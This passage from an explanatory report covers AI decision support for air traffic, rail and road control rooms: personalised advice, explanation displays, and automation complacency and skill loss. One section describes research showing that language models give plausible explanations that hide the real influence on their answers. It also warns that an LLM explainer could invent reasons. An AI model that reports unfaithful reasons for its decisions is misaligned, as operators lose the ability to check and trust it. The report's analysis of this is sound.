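| Sweden, 68° | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimised, both ahead of group |
| Sweden, 134° | 10.5 miles | Personal and group, both ahead of optimised |

The controllers' changes to the advice followed a similar pattern. In the first situation in Italy, they altered the distance between the aircraft by an average of 0.54 miles after an optimised advisory and 1.62 miles after a personal one. In the same situation in Sweden, the averages were 2.02 miles after an optimised advisory and 0.70 miles after a personal one.

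A likely reason is that the researchers had given the optimiser different options for each trial. In Italy it recommended a small, early turn that left a fairly narrow gap. In Sweden it waited longer and aimed for a gap of more than 10 miles, which was more than many controllers wanted.

The personal models had problems too. The project had too little data to train them properly, so the researchers built each one from patterns in the controller's six attempts at a situation. A few controllers solved it the same way every time, but most varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much. In the first Italian situation, with only the heading line on screen, controllers rated the optimised advisory as more like their own solution than the personal one, so the personal advisory there evidently didn't reflect their own approach very well.

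The researchers split the controllers into those whose usual distance was close to the optimiser's and those whose usual distance was further from it. The first group generally responded better to optimised advice. For example, when the advice came with the full explanation in the second Italian situation, the median change to the distance was zero in the first group and 2.57 miles in the other.

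The researchers made this split after noticing a pattern in the data, and each group had only seven or nine people. If they compared the groups on all seven measures for every version and situation, they made 84 comparisons, and about four would look significant by chance. They found 11 significant differences, ten of which favoured the group with the closer match. The pattern is therefore probably real, although any single result could be due to chance.

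Greater transparency brought no overall improvement, and responses tended to be slightly worse. When the tool shows its target distance, a controller who prefers a different one can immediately see the mismatch. Westin and colleagues argue that transparency should help controllers make informed decisions rather than make them agree with the tool more often.

MAHALO concludes that personalisation makes an advisory system more acceptable and easier to work with, but its results support this only in part. Agreement ratings for personal advice were not higher than for both alternatives in any of the four cases, and in one they were lower than for the optimiser's advice. MUFASA's evidence is stronger because its advisories were the controllers' own solutions, but it shows what a nearly perfect copy could achieve, and MAHALO shows how hard it is to make one.

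The results do support a simpler kind of personalisation, which Westin and colleagues suggest for future research. Controllers could set the distance they prefer, within safe limits, and the software could optimise the rest. In the example at the start, a controller who prefers 10 miles would get the 10-degree turn, and one content with 7 would get the 5-degree turn. The software would need only one setting per controller and no record of past decisions.

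### Mixing habit and efficiency

Training a full personal model takes far more work. The 2025 survey describes a study that recorded more than 570 conflict scenarios from two controllers, yet its models could predict only turns. The more consistent controller accepted the other's solution only when it looked identical to the one he or she preferred. The other controller, who had less radar experience, sometimes adopted the first's solutions when they seemed more efficient. With only two people, this is at most weak evidence that personalized advice matters more to experienced controllers.

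The same researchers later tried a compromise, in which the software scores each possible solution for its match with the controller's habits and for efficiency, then combines the two. Invented scores for the three left turns show how the weights affect the advice for a controller who usually leaves about 10 miles:

| Turn | Match with habit | Efficiency | Equal weights | Habit counts for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
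| 3° | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| 5° | 0.7 | 0.8 | **0.75** | 0.72 |
| 10° | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 | **0.88** |

In one experiment, controllers liked the familiar solution best, with the compromise close behind and the most efficient solution last. The survey proposes that a centre start with mostly familiar advice and slowly give efficiency more weight as controllers get used to the tool. This raises a question of consent, since controllers should know if the software is gradually changing how they work.

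As part of the JARVIS project, a trial in Toulouse in March 2025 compared advice from a model trained on real controllers' decisions with advice based on expert judgement. Eight controllers with more than ten years' experience worked with conflict detection alone and with each kind of advice added. The comparison could show whether training a model is worthwhile when experts can write down good solutions themselves. ENAC (2025), the French civil aviation university that hosted the trial, held a dry run at the start of the month and the first real-time validation session from 24 to 28 March. Unmanned Airspace reported that SESAR thought it too early to give even provisional outcomes, so the trial does not yet provide evidence for either kind of advice.

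### How long the advice stays valid

An aircraft at 480 knots covers 4 miles in 30 seconds. In that time a controller may still be reading an advisory, checking it or waiting for a gap on the radio. In the example, waiting half a minute before the 5-degree turn reduces the separation from 7.2 miles to 6.9, which hardly matters. In a crowded sector, the same delay could put the turning aircraft in the path of a third.

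To allow for a delay before the aircraft starts a manoeuvre, AWARE's tool checks each one three times, as if it started immediately, after 15 seconds and after 30 seconds. It treats the manoeuvre as conflict-free only if all three versions are. The advice is valid for 30 seconds, after which the tool calculates again. Pérez-Castán and colleagues treat the 30 seconds as adjustable, which is sensible because a busy controller may need longer.

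Another method, from Chen, Ren and colleagues' *Conflict Detection and Resolution Considering Human–Machine and Air–Ground Interaction*, plans around the controller's time as well as the aircraft's. Each rerouted flight needs one instruction to turn away and another to turn back towards its route. The software reserves 2.76 seconds for the controller's decision and 17.74 seconds for each of the two exchanges with the pilot, or about 38 seconds per flight. It never schedules two of these tasks at once, because a controller can't talk to two pilots at the same time.

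In a computer simulation, this method solved every conflict at 60 flights an hour, which Chen and colleagues say is twice the busiest real traffic. At 160 flights an hour, its success rate was up to 24.3 per cent lower than that of a version with no limit on the controller's time. Research that assumes instant execution can therefore make a tool appear able to handle traffic that no controller could keep up with.

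The simulation had no controllers, and its aircraft flew four straight routes at a single level. The decision time of under three seconds is also optimistic. It may be enough to react to an advisory but hardly enough to check it. The Swedish experts in Lundberg and colleagues' study expected to need about ten seconds to check one shortcut.

Frequent updates can change the advice while the controller is reading it. Chen and colleagues' software recalculates every five seconds, but to save computing time, it first looks for a solution close to the previous one. This should also keep the advice steadier. A designer could go further by leaving each advisory on screen until the controller has dealt with it, and clearly marking it if it becomes unsafe.

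Operators in other control rooms usually have longer to decide, but their options also expire. Mussi and colleagues describe how power grid engineers work out the "last time to decide" by subtracting the time an action takes from the deadline. The same calculation works for railways. If a freight train is due to leave a station at 10:08, and changing the plan and informing the driver takes two minutes, a dispatcher who wants to hold the train has to decide by 10:06. A tool that still offers the option at 10:07 is out of date.

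### Evidence for and against each option

A tool can also set out several options, with the evidence for and against each, and let the operator choose without a recommendation. AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control, has taken an interest in this approach. The project aims for AI to complement human decisions, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation*.

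Leyli-abadi and colleagues, writing for the project, describe GridOptions as the first AI decision-support tool in the control room of an electricity transmission operator. It searches for good solutions that differ from one another, so the operator doesn't get several versions of the same idea. The researchers argue that this makes better use of people's expertise than a recommendation they can only accept or reject, and expect it to reduce both excessive trust and excessive distrust.

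The earlier example of a late passenger train and a freight train on a single track shows what this could mean for a dispatcher. A tool that minimises total delay would simply recommend sending the freight train first. A tool that shows evidence might display this:

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger train first | Passengers arrive 11 minutes late, and most make their connection | Freight train leaves 11 minutes late |
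| Freight train first | Adds 7 minutes of delay instead of 11; freight train leaves on time | Passengers arrive 18 minutes late, and 40 miss the last bus |

The dispatcher may also have information the software lacks, such as that the bus company will hold the bus if somebody calls. The table shows why that call is worth making, which a recommendation alone would not.

Dispatchers can also propose an option of their own and have the software check it, so they don't have to start from one it suggests. Mussi and colleagues include this in their design for joint decision-making on the railway, in which people and AI take turns suggesting solutions and testing each other's.

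One good objection to this approach is that reading evidence takes time, and an air traffic controller with a minute to act may be better off with one clear answer. Another is that the designer still decides which options and facts to show, so a one-sided selection could steer the operator as effectively as a recommendation. Some pilots in *Beyond Recommendations* tended to prefer options that the software had not highlighted as having possible problems, even though they had considered whether the highlights mattered. An operator could reject an option with three minor drawbacks on display for a worse one whose drawback the software hasn't detected.

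AI4REALNET's argument for railways is also based on reasoning and on experience with power grids, not on a trial with dispatchers. It is still plausible, because a dispatcher often has several minutes to decide, and the difficult part is weighing one group's delay against another's.

Germany's railways have developed tools that recommend actions. Dispatchers at DB InfraGO, which runs most of the country's tracks, have often relied on experience or on schemes prepared for particular scenarios, according to *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (2025). ADA-PMB uses an optimisation model to recommend actions to them in near real time. Deutsche Bahn stresses in *AI in dispatching for a more modern railroad* (2024) that dispatchers keep full authority to act. Research on how well dispatchers work with such advice is at an early stage. *Cooperation between a human traffic manager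 and an AI assistant*, for example, describes a first version of a railway assistant and offers preliminary results from small experiments.

### Response plans on the road

Road operators usually respond to an incident by choosing from plans that the agencies along the route have agreed in advance. The motorway authority may control the signs while a city controls the traffic lights on the diversion route, so neither can carry out a whole plan alone.

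Two American corridors built decision-support systems around such plans. In 2013, as part of a federal programme called Integrated Corridor Management, new systems went live on US-75 north of Dallas and Interstate 15 north of San Diego. Both combined data from the motorway, nearby streets and public transport. The software worked in roughly the same order as an experienced operator:

1. Rules select the plans that suit the location and severity of the incident, and the time of day.
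2. The software rules out plans that depend on unavailable equipment or on a road that is already congested.
3. A traffic model predicts the next half-hour or hour with each remaining plan, and with no action at all.
4. The software ranks the plans by their predicted effect on delay.
5. The agencies approve or reject the best plan, then watch the traffic and end the plan when the road recovers.

Agreeing on the plans in advance saves time at the last step, because the city has already decided what it will allow on its streets. The city's operator only has to check for anything unusual that makes the plan unsuitable that day, such as a street fair on the diversion route. The designers of San Diego's system also wanted it to carry out agreed plans with little operator involvement, which is easier to justify when the agencies have already consented to every possible action.

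The earlier motorway crash, which blocked a lane for 30 minutes, shows how the ranking works. With no diversion, drivers lost 420 vehicle-hours. One possible plan would divert 600 vehicles an hour while the lane is closed. Each diverted driver would take 10 minutes longer, and the changed lights would delay other traffic in the town by 60 vehicle-hours.

| Response | Delay on the motorway | Delay elsewhere | Total vehicle-hours |
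|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 420 | 0 | 420 |
| Diversion, as planned | 180 | 110 | 290 |
| Diversion, half as many drivers obey | 289 | 85 | 374 |

The plan's net benefit falls from 130 vehicle-hours to 46 if only half as many drivers follow the signs. If the changed lights added 110 vehicle-hours of delay in the town instead of 60, the plan would do slightly more harm than good at the lower number. A pilot nearly always follows a clearance or explains why not, so an air traffic tool can mostly ignore uncertainty about compliance. A road tool has to estimate how many drivers will comply, and operators should be able to see that estimate.

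Before the two systems opened, consultants for the US Department of Transportation used simulations to forecast savings of about 740,000 person-hours of travel a year in Dallas and 246,000 in San Diego. Over ten years, they expected benefits of roughly 20 times the cost in Dallas and ten times in San Diego. These figures covered the whole programme, including better travel information and public transport, so they don't isolate the effect of the recommendations alone.

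They were also forecasts based on assumptions about drivers, not measurements of a working system. Measuring the real effect is difficult because no two crashes are alike, and operators may already have been diverting traffic around the worst ones before they had the software. For a fairer comparison, an agency could record the recommended plan for every incident, including those where an operator rejected it or another agency did not respond in time. It could then compare incidents where the plan was used with similar ones where it was not.

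## Explaining a recommendation

An operator who rejects a response plan may have found a mistake in it, or may not have understood why the software recommended it. An explanation could help in either case, but its content should depend on how the operator will use it.

### Four purposes

In the earlier example, a 5-degree left turn would take the northbound aircraft safely behind the eastbound one. Controllers might want an explanation of this turn for four reasons.

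| Purpose | When | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting good advice | Seconds before giving the clearance | The resulting distance, and confirmation that the turn affects nobody else |
| Rejecting bad advice | The same few seconds | Anything the tool has assumed or left out, such as a route change it has not received |
| Learning the tool's limits | In training or after a shift | How the tool handled many conflicts, including those it got wrong |
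| Accounting for a decision | Hours to months later | A record of the traffic, the advice, the software version and the controller's response |

To accept good advice and reject bad advice, an operator needs nearly opposite information at the same moment. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes experiments, not about traffic, in which people made better use of an AI's answers if they saw reasons for an answer when their trust in the AI was low and reasons against it when their trust was high. The experiments relied on people's own ratings of their trust, but a controller could not stop to give a rating before every clearance.

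Developers and regulators also need explanations. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study of a hypothetical trial, describes a developer who needs the software's internal values to investigate a failure and a regulator who needs evidence that the software meets the standards set for controllers. Neither kind of information would help a controller who has ten seconds to decide.

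Trials often measure whether an explanation makes people accept advice more often, which is misleading if some of the advice is wrong. Suppose a tool gives 100 advisories, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. These invented figures compare a persuasive explanation with one that exposes the tool's assumptions:

| Explanation | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
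|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 4 | 76 | 78 |
| Persuasive | 81 | 9 | 90 | 82 |
| Exposes assumptions | 76 | 1 | 77 | 85 |

The persuasive explanation has by far the highest acceptance rate. It leads to more correct decisions than no explanation, but controllers also follow more than twice as many wrong advisories. That is a bad trade-off in air traffic control, because a controller who rejects a good turn can usually find another, while a wrong turn may put two aircraft too close together.

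A better test counts separately how often people correctly switch to the AI's answer and how often they correctly keep their own. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of operators who protect drones from cyberattacks, makes both counts possible by recording people's decisions before and after they use the AI. A traffic simulation could do the same if some of the AI's advice were wrong.

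### When controllers want reasons

In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) asked eight licensed air traffic controllers from four countries to imagine a busy sector in which an AI had detected a conflict and recommended turning one aircraft and changing the other's level. The researchers then asked whether each of 11 goals a controller might have would require an explanation.

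All eight controllers wanted an explanation when writing a report, and seven when justifying the decision to a supervisor. Six wanted one when learning from the AI, or when it had treated two similar conflicts differently. Half wanted one in each of three other cases: when they disagreed with the advice, wanted to adjust it, or had several objectives to balance. When the advice matched their own plan, only one controller wanted an explanation, and only on request.

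The same controllers tended to rank reports and supervisors as the least important of the 11 goals, and safety as the most important, although the differences in ranking were not statistically significant. The high demand for explanations in reports therefore doesn't mean that developers should build those first. Controllers may want them because they have time to read when writing a report.

Explanations also seem to do little to persuade sceptics. Five of the eight thought an explanation unnecessary when they doubted a new system, and one argued that someone who distrusted the system would also distrust its explanations. But one controller thought an explanation could completely change a decision if it revealed something the controller had missed. Fennedy and colleagues recommend explaining why the tool did not choose the controller's preferred solution, which is usually what someone who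 disagrees wants to know.

Two controllers liked the idea that an AI could write a report in a way that protected them. An accident investigator, however, needs a record that nobody has shaped after the event. A control centre could meet both needs by saving the AI's advice and the data behind it when the advice is given, and keeping the controller's own account separate.

Eight people described what they would expect from an imaginary tool. For live traffic, they suggested a "Why?" button that would highlight the relevant aircraft or show a few keywords. They suggested fuller explanations for radar replays afterwards.

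### The ARTIMATION trial

ARTIMATION, a European project, tested on-screen explanations with 21 participants. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues) reports eleven experts and ten students in its methods section, which fits the rest of the results, but its abstract swaps the two numbers. Most of the experts were instructors, and the students were about to leave for their first control centres.

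The advice came from a genetic algorithm, which generates many sets of flight paths, keeps mostly the best and recombines them over many rounds. It scored each set by how long any conflict lasted, how far the aircraft flew and how many instructions the controller would have to give. Participants saw its solution in three forms:

- The "black box" drew the recommended paths, the order of the instructions and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
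- The heat map added green areas where the algorithm had found safe paths and red areas where it had found conflicts.
- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and a version for a controller who acted late.

For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the display for 30 to 60 seconds and drew the solution they would use. They then rated their understanding and said whether they agreed with the advice. Further questionnaires covered trust, ease of use and willingness to use the tool. Sensors recorded brain activity and skin response.

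| | Black box | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' understanding of how the advice arose (1 to 5) | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Students' understanding (1 to 5) | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Experts who preferred it | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Students who preferred it | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Participants rated their understanding of how the advice had arisen highest with the black box, a display that showed nothing about the process. Across the whole group, these ratings were significantly higher than those for the storyboard. This suggests that the ratings reflected how clear the picture was more than what participants knew about the algorithm. Asking participants to predict the algorithm's next solution would have been more informative.

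Students trusted the advice more than experts did and rated the displays as easier to use. Experts treated their own solution as the standard for judging the advice, while students gave the two equal weight and more often doubted their own when they differed. A convincing explanation of wrong advice could therefore do more harm to a newcomer. Some students liked the heat map because it let them work out their own solution, and participants noted that it let them account for factors, such as turbulence, that the algorithm might not consider.

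The brain recordings gave a different result, with students responding best to the heat map and experts to the storyboard. None of those differences was statistically significant, so they are a weak reason to discount what the experts said.

Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving explanations out when a controller has very little time, and using them in training and in reviews after a shift. Experts worried about the time needed to check the extra information, and participants warned that the heat map could hide aircraft on the radar. Two controllers cautioned that trainees who saw the tool too early might copy it before developing their own methods.

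The trial supports clearly showing a plan more than showing a bare instruction, because even the black-box version included the paths, the distance and the order of the steps. It is weak evidence of how long reading takes, since all participants had to spend at least 30 seconds looking and had no other traffic to control.

### Three ways to explain one turn

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about live traffic and proposes a minimal display for Mallard, a Project Bluebird program. Controllers would see each aircraft's intended path, the points where it will need instructions, the clearances ready for review, and any conflict alerts with suggested solutions. A separate view for training and review replays each conflict and shows how the program classified it, which strategy it chose and what it changed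 in the plan. The team had built prototypes of both but had not yet tested them with controllers.

Applied to the 5-degree turn, Mallard's approach can be compared with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, such as Maastricht's LORD, and with a written explanation. (Mallard itself would move the aircraft to a parallel lane, because it is designed for airspace with fixed routes.)

| Display | What the controller sees | What remains unclear | Estimated reading time |
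|---|---|---|---|
| Intended path | A line bending left behind the eastbound aircraft | Why the tool chose left, and what else would work | 1 to 2 seconds |
| Safe and unsafe headings | An unsafe band from about 1 degree left to 16 degrees right | Why the tool chose 5 degrees and not 10 | 3 seconds or more, depending on traffic |
| Text | "Turn 5 degrees left to pass 7.2 miles behind the eastbound aircraft. Turning right would need at least 17 degrees." | Anything the writer left out | About 5 seconds |

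The estimate for the text assumes a normal reading speed of four words a second, and the other two are rougher guesses. An aircraft flies only 0.7 miles in five seconds, but the controller spends that time looking away from the other aircraft, and must do so again for the next advisory. The diagram shows without words why the tool didn't recommend a right turn, though each nearby aircraft can add another unsafe area to it. Measured differences may be small, since MAHALO found that adding the diagram or text to a heading line had no significant effect on response time.

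A diagram can also repeat the tool's mistakes. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, tested a diagram with 16 students and staff at Delft, none of them professional controllers. In half of the measured runs, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 miles behind its real one, which made three of the four advisories wrong. The diagram used the same false position, so the bad advice looked safe. The only clue was that the unsafe area in the diagram did not line up with the aircraft on the radar.

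Participants often accepted the wrong advice, and only three rejected all or nearly all of it. Sometimes they accepted an advisory to gain control of the aircraft and then steered it themselves. Half the participants could highlight which aircraft had caused which unsafe area. This helped them diagnose the fault in complex traffic, but they did not reject significantly more wrong advisories, and in one of the four conditions they took longer to respond. An explanation can expose bad data only if there is independent information to compare the data with, such as the radar position in this study.

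Another easy option is to mark the aircraft that the software took into account. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had controllers watch two Project Bluebird programs, the rule-based Hawk and the optimising Falcon, with those aircraft marked on the display. The controllers noticed that Hawk was treating one aircraft as a risk because a faster one was catching up with it at 12 knots. At that speed it takes 25 minutes to close 5 miles, so they judged Hawk too cautious. Falcon also displayed its full plans for several aircraft, which one commenter described as "a lot to interpret".

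That is useful evidence for catching poor reasoning, although the controllers only watched and were not timed. The study also showed that explanation has limits, since controllers could follow what a program was doing and still distrust it for repeatedly solving problems in ways they considered unprofessional.

Comparable trials with rail dispatchers and road operators are hard to find. On German railways, the slow part of handling a recommendation may be finding the trains it refers to. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* describes dispatchers who read each recommendation in a separate window, then look up the train numbers in the main control system. The developers plan to show a warning sign, the advice and its effects at the relevant place in the main system, which would save time regardless of what the explanation contained.

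Road operators usually have time for only a sentence or two of explanation. The Grenoble researchers wanted them to be able to ask for the reason behind a suggested response. For the diversion in the earlier example, the most useful explanation would be how many drivers are assumed to obey the signs, because the benefit depends heavily on that number.

### Asking a language model why

A language model would let operators ask their own questions instead of reading a fixed explanation. Six of the eight controllers in the 11-goal study had used tools such as ChatGPT for other tasks, and the researchers suggested exploring a conversational format.

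Most existing work concerns decisions that allow more time. *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (2026) describes CHATATC, an assistant for traffic flow managers that draws on more than 80,000 records of ground delay programmes, which hold flights at their departure airports when the destination is too busy. CHATATC can find and summarise past events, and a flow manager has time to check its answer against the records.

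*Automating the loop in traffic incident management on highway* (Cercola, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) proposes two designs for motorway radio-room operators. One combines a language model with an optimiser, and the other leaves the whole decision to the language model. The combined design is better for explaining recommendations because the language model can report the optimiser's actual scores. If the language model decides alone, there is no separate calculation to check its reasons against.

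The closest rail example is *A Driver Advisory System Based on Large Language Model for High-speed Train* (2025), which concerns drivers rather than control-room staff.

Fluent text can hide poor decisions. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) prompts a model to answer as a US controller, in precise official phraseology and without explaining its reasoning. A model could follow those instructions perfectly and still give the wrong clearance.

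An explanation can also be wrong even when the decision is right. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A, but their explanations rarely mentioned the pattern and gave other plausible reasons. Those models are now old, but the experiment shows that a model's explanation can differ from what influenced its answer.

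The risk is greater if one program calculates the advice and a language model explains it without access to the calculation. ARTIMATION's algorithm scored conflicts, distance and the number of instructions. A language model that said the algorithm chose a route to avoid turbulence would be wrong about the reason, even if the route did avoid turbulence. Mallard stops searching when it finds a safe plan for the whole sector, so describing its choice as the shortest safe route could mislead a controller into thinking Mallard had compared all the safe routes.

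If a program learned by trial and error, the reason for its recommendation may lie in its training rather than in the current traffic. For example, it might recommend a sharp turn because its designers gave too much weight to staying on the planned route. An explanation that described only the nearby aircraft would leave this out.

Controllers can check a statement about traffic, such as "these two aircraft will meet at 30,000 feet in five minutes", against the radar, but they can't check a statement about how the software reached its decision. *AviationLMM* (2026) proposes an assistant that would attach evidence and a measure of uncertainty to each suggestion. This would make statements about traffic easier to verify, but not necessarily statements about the software's reasoning.

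Developers can test whether a stated reason mattered by changing the condition it cites and running the tool again. For example, if the tool cites an eastbound aircraft as the reason for a left turn, they can remove that aircraft from the simulation. If the tool still recommends the turn, the explanation was at best incomplete. For live use, filling a fixed sentence with the solver's own figures would be safer than having a chatbot write the explanation, because the sentence would not contain an invented reason, though it would answer fewer questions.

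## Keeping operators able to catch errors and take over

Operators can check a recommendation against the traffic only if they are still following the traffic themselves. A good tool gradually weakens the habit of checking, because most checks find nothing wrong. Operators can then fail in four ways, each of which looks different in the control room.

A controller may accept wrong advice, for example by clicking "accept" when a tool recommends a left turn into the path of a third aircraft. The logs may show that controllers accepted advisories faster than anyone could have read them and looked at the nearby aircraft.

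A controller can also miss a conflict because the tool missed it. No alert appears, so nobody looks, and there is no operator response to log. The centre may find out only from a loss of separation or a pilot's report. The same thing happens on the road when a car stops in the dark, the detector doesn't register it, and no operator is scanning the cameras.

An operator who loses the traffic picture no longer knows where the vehicles are, where they are going or which will need attention next. This may do no harm until the operator has to take over. A controller in that position asks pilots for information they have already given, or handles aircraft in the order they call instead of in order of urgency.

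Operators lose skill over months or years. An operator whose skill has declined may still understand the traffic well but be slow to work out a solution, or lose track of a plan that involves ten aircraft.

Automation complacency, or checking a tool too little because it is usually right, leads operators to accept wrong advice and overlook problems the tool missed. The out-of-the-loop problem, which Bainbridge foresaw, covers the other two failures, which are loss of skill and loss of awareness of current traffic. A centre has to know which failure it is dealing with, because simulator practice can restore a controller's skill but not their awareness of where aircraft are during a shift.

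### When a conflict aid is wrong

*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) reports two experiments in which experienced, fully qualified controllers worked with and without a conflict detection aid. They worked in simulated "Free Flight", a concept in which pilots choose their own routes and controllers mostly monitor. In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower workload with it. In the second the aid was inaccurate, and they detected one particular conflict better without it.

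One conflict can't show how often controllers would miss such failures. Under Free Flight, controllers also had less reason to follow each aircraft than they would if they were issuing clearances. In a 2001 study, the same two researchers had found that controllers detected conflicts later when they only monitored traffic than when they controlled it. The effect may therefore be weaker in today's sectors and stronger in future sectors where software gives most of the instructions.

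An earlier laboratory experiment, published by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh in 1993, helps to explain the result. Twenty-four people with no pilot training did two flying tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They detected about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People whose only task was to monitor the system caught nearly all of them. Complacency therefore seems to come as much from how people divide their attention as from laziness or excessive trust, and operators in a busy control room have many competing tasks.

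In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) pooled 12 studies for the FAA and estimated that people start to do better with a tool when about 65 per cent of its responses are correct. The estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 39 to 72 per cent.

The score is also easy to misuse, because it depends on which responses count. The detector in the earlier example classified 99 per cent of all pairs correctly, but only 9 per cent when the harmless pairs it correctly ignored are excluded. Rein and colleagues had this problem with the FAA's conflict probe, which looks up to 20 minutes ahead. Its accuracy was above the upper bound of the confidence interval when they counted a large set of harmless pairs, and below the lower bound when they counted none.

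The 65 per cent figure also describes average performance, including the times the tool was right, so a tool can pass that threshold and still make a controller worse at finding a conflict the tool misses.

### Stages, levels and a dispute about experts

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments on what happens as automation does more of a task and takes over the task's later stages. Routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when the automation went from interpreting information to choosing an action.

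For a traffic centre, this suggests that an advisory tool carries more risk than a conflict detector, because a controller using a detector must still look at the surrounding aircraft to find a solution. Detectors still carry some risk, since controllers in NASA's 2015 simulation who left detection to the software seemed to know less about the other traffic.

Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off applies to professionals. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported in 2020 that they had not found it among licensed nuclear plant operators in realistic simulators. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that those studies had not properly tested what happens when automation fails. Experienced crews may well cope better than students, but experience did not fully protect controllers in the 2005 experiment.

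A study of radiologists supports the same view. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions for classifying breast scans, which the radiologists believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the least and the most experienced groups both classified about 80 per cent of scans correctly. When it was wrong, this fell to about 20 per cent for the least experienced and 45 per cent for the most experienced. Controllers have less time to check an advisory than radiologists have to check a scan, but they also see the traffic develop and may spot the mistake later.

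There is some evidence that people adjust to unreliable tools without help. *Coping with Unreliable Automation* (Morar, 2018) describes three experiments at the University of Birmingham on decision support for road traffic, part of the same European project as the Grenoble study. Participants changed how they searched for information and made decisions according to how reliable the computer was, even without explicit feedback. Whether they looked for more information could depend more on the screen's appearance than on the effort of getting it.

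That is encouraging for designers, because a screen is easier to change than a person's habits. But the first experiment used students, who had no time to develop a habit of relying on the tool. People can also adjust only to errors they notice, and a road operator whose tool is wrong twice a month has very few errors to learn from.

### What happens as the tool improves

If a tool gives 200 recommendations in a shift and 2 per cent are wrong, it makes four errors. An operator who catches three lets one through. The number of errors that get through is *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*), where *N* is the number of recommendations, *e* is the share that are wrong and *c* is the share of errors the operator catches.

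| Wrong recommendations per shift | Share the operator catches | Errors caught | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (2%) | 75% | 3 | 1 |
| 2 (1%) | 75% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 (1%) | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (1%) | 25% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 (0.5%) | 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 (0.5%) | 0% | 0 | 1 |

If the supplier halves the tool's error rate and the operator checks as carefully as before, one error gets through every two shifts. If the operator relaxes and catches only half the errors, one gets through every shift, the same as before the improvement. If the operator catches only a quarter, more errors get through than with the original tool.

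In the last row, the tool makes a quarter of its original errors and the operator catches none, so as many errors reach the traffic as at the start. A manager who counted only those errors would see no change, even though the operator no longer adds any protection.

Operators tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. In a study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), volunteers searching simulated luggage images for tools missed 7 per cent of them when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. If a decision-support system makes 200 recommendations a shift and is wrong once in 10,000, it will make one error every 50 shifts on average, and an operator might work for months without seeing any.

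An operator can also add errors by rejecting good advice. Suppose that the tool alone would make four errors in 200 decisions, and so would an operator working alone and following the traffic closely. When they work together, the operator catches three of the tool's errors but needlessly overrules ten good recommendations. At the operator's 2 per cent error rate, those ten decisions add 0.2 errors on average. With the one error the operator missed, the total is 1.2, compared with four for either alone.

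An operator who has lost track of the traffic might catch only one of the tool's four errors, overrule the same ten good recommendations and get two of the replacements wrong. Together they would then make five errors, more than either the tool or the operator would make alone. These numbers are invented, but the pair beats the tool only if the operator catches more errors than he or she adds. The 106 pooled experiments described earlier suggest that people often fail to do this when the AI is better at the task than they are.

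### How the picture and the skill fade

In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, people made navigation decisions with an automated adviser, which then failed. Those who had been watching it make the decisions took longest to decide for themselves. They still knew the basic facts but were worse at understanding what they meant. A controller in the same state could probably read out every aircraft's level without realising which two were about to conflict.

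The controllers Mackay studied in Paris could take over from a colleague in about a minute, using the radar and the flight strips. But the colleague was there to answer questions and had handled the traffic in a way they would recognise. A controller who takes over from failed software may get no briefing and may have to work with a plan that no person would have made. The problem is worst when the software handles some flights from start to finish, because controllers pay less attention to those flights.

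Some skills fade more than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If controllers are similar, then after years of using an advisory tool they will still know how to give a clearance but may have trouble planning several moves ahead.

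Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the share in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before they started using it to 22.4 per cent in the months after. The patients or the doctors' workload may have differed between the two periods, so the AI may not explain the whole drop. An air traffic centre could get better evidence of whether a tool weakens its controllers' skills by having them repeat a standard exercise without the tool every year.

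The evidence from air traffic control is mostly indirect. In *Cognitive Resilience and Human-AI Teaming in Air Traffic Control*, Torsi, Bonelli and colleagues argue that uncritical acceptance of advice makes operators less vigilant and can erode their skills, but they did not measure either effect. They report that controllers in preliminary tests of CODA, an adaptive assistant, felt their workload was lower in dense traffic and detected conflicts faster. Those tests measured controllers with a working assistant, so they don't show how the same people would perform without it after a year of using it.

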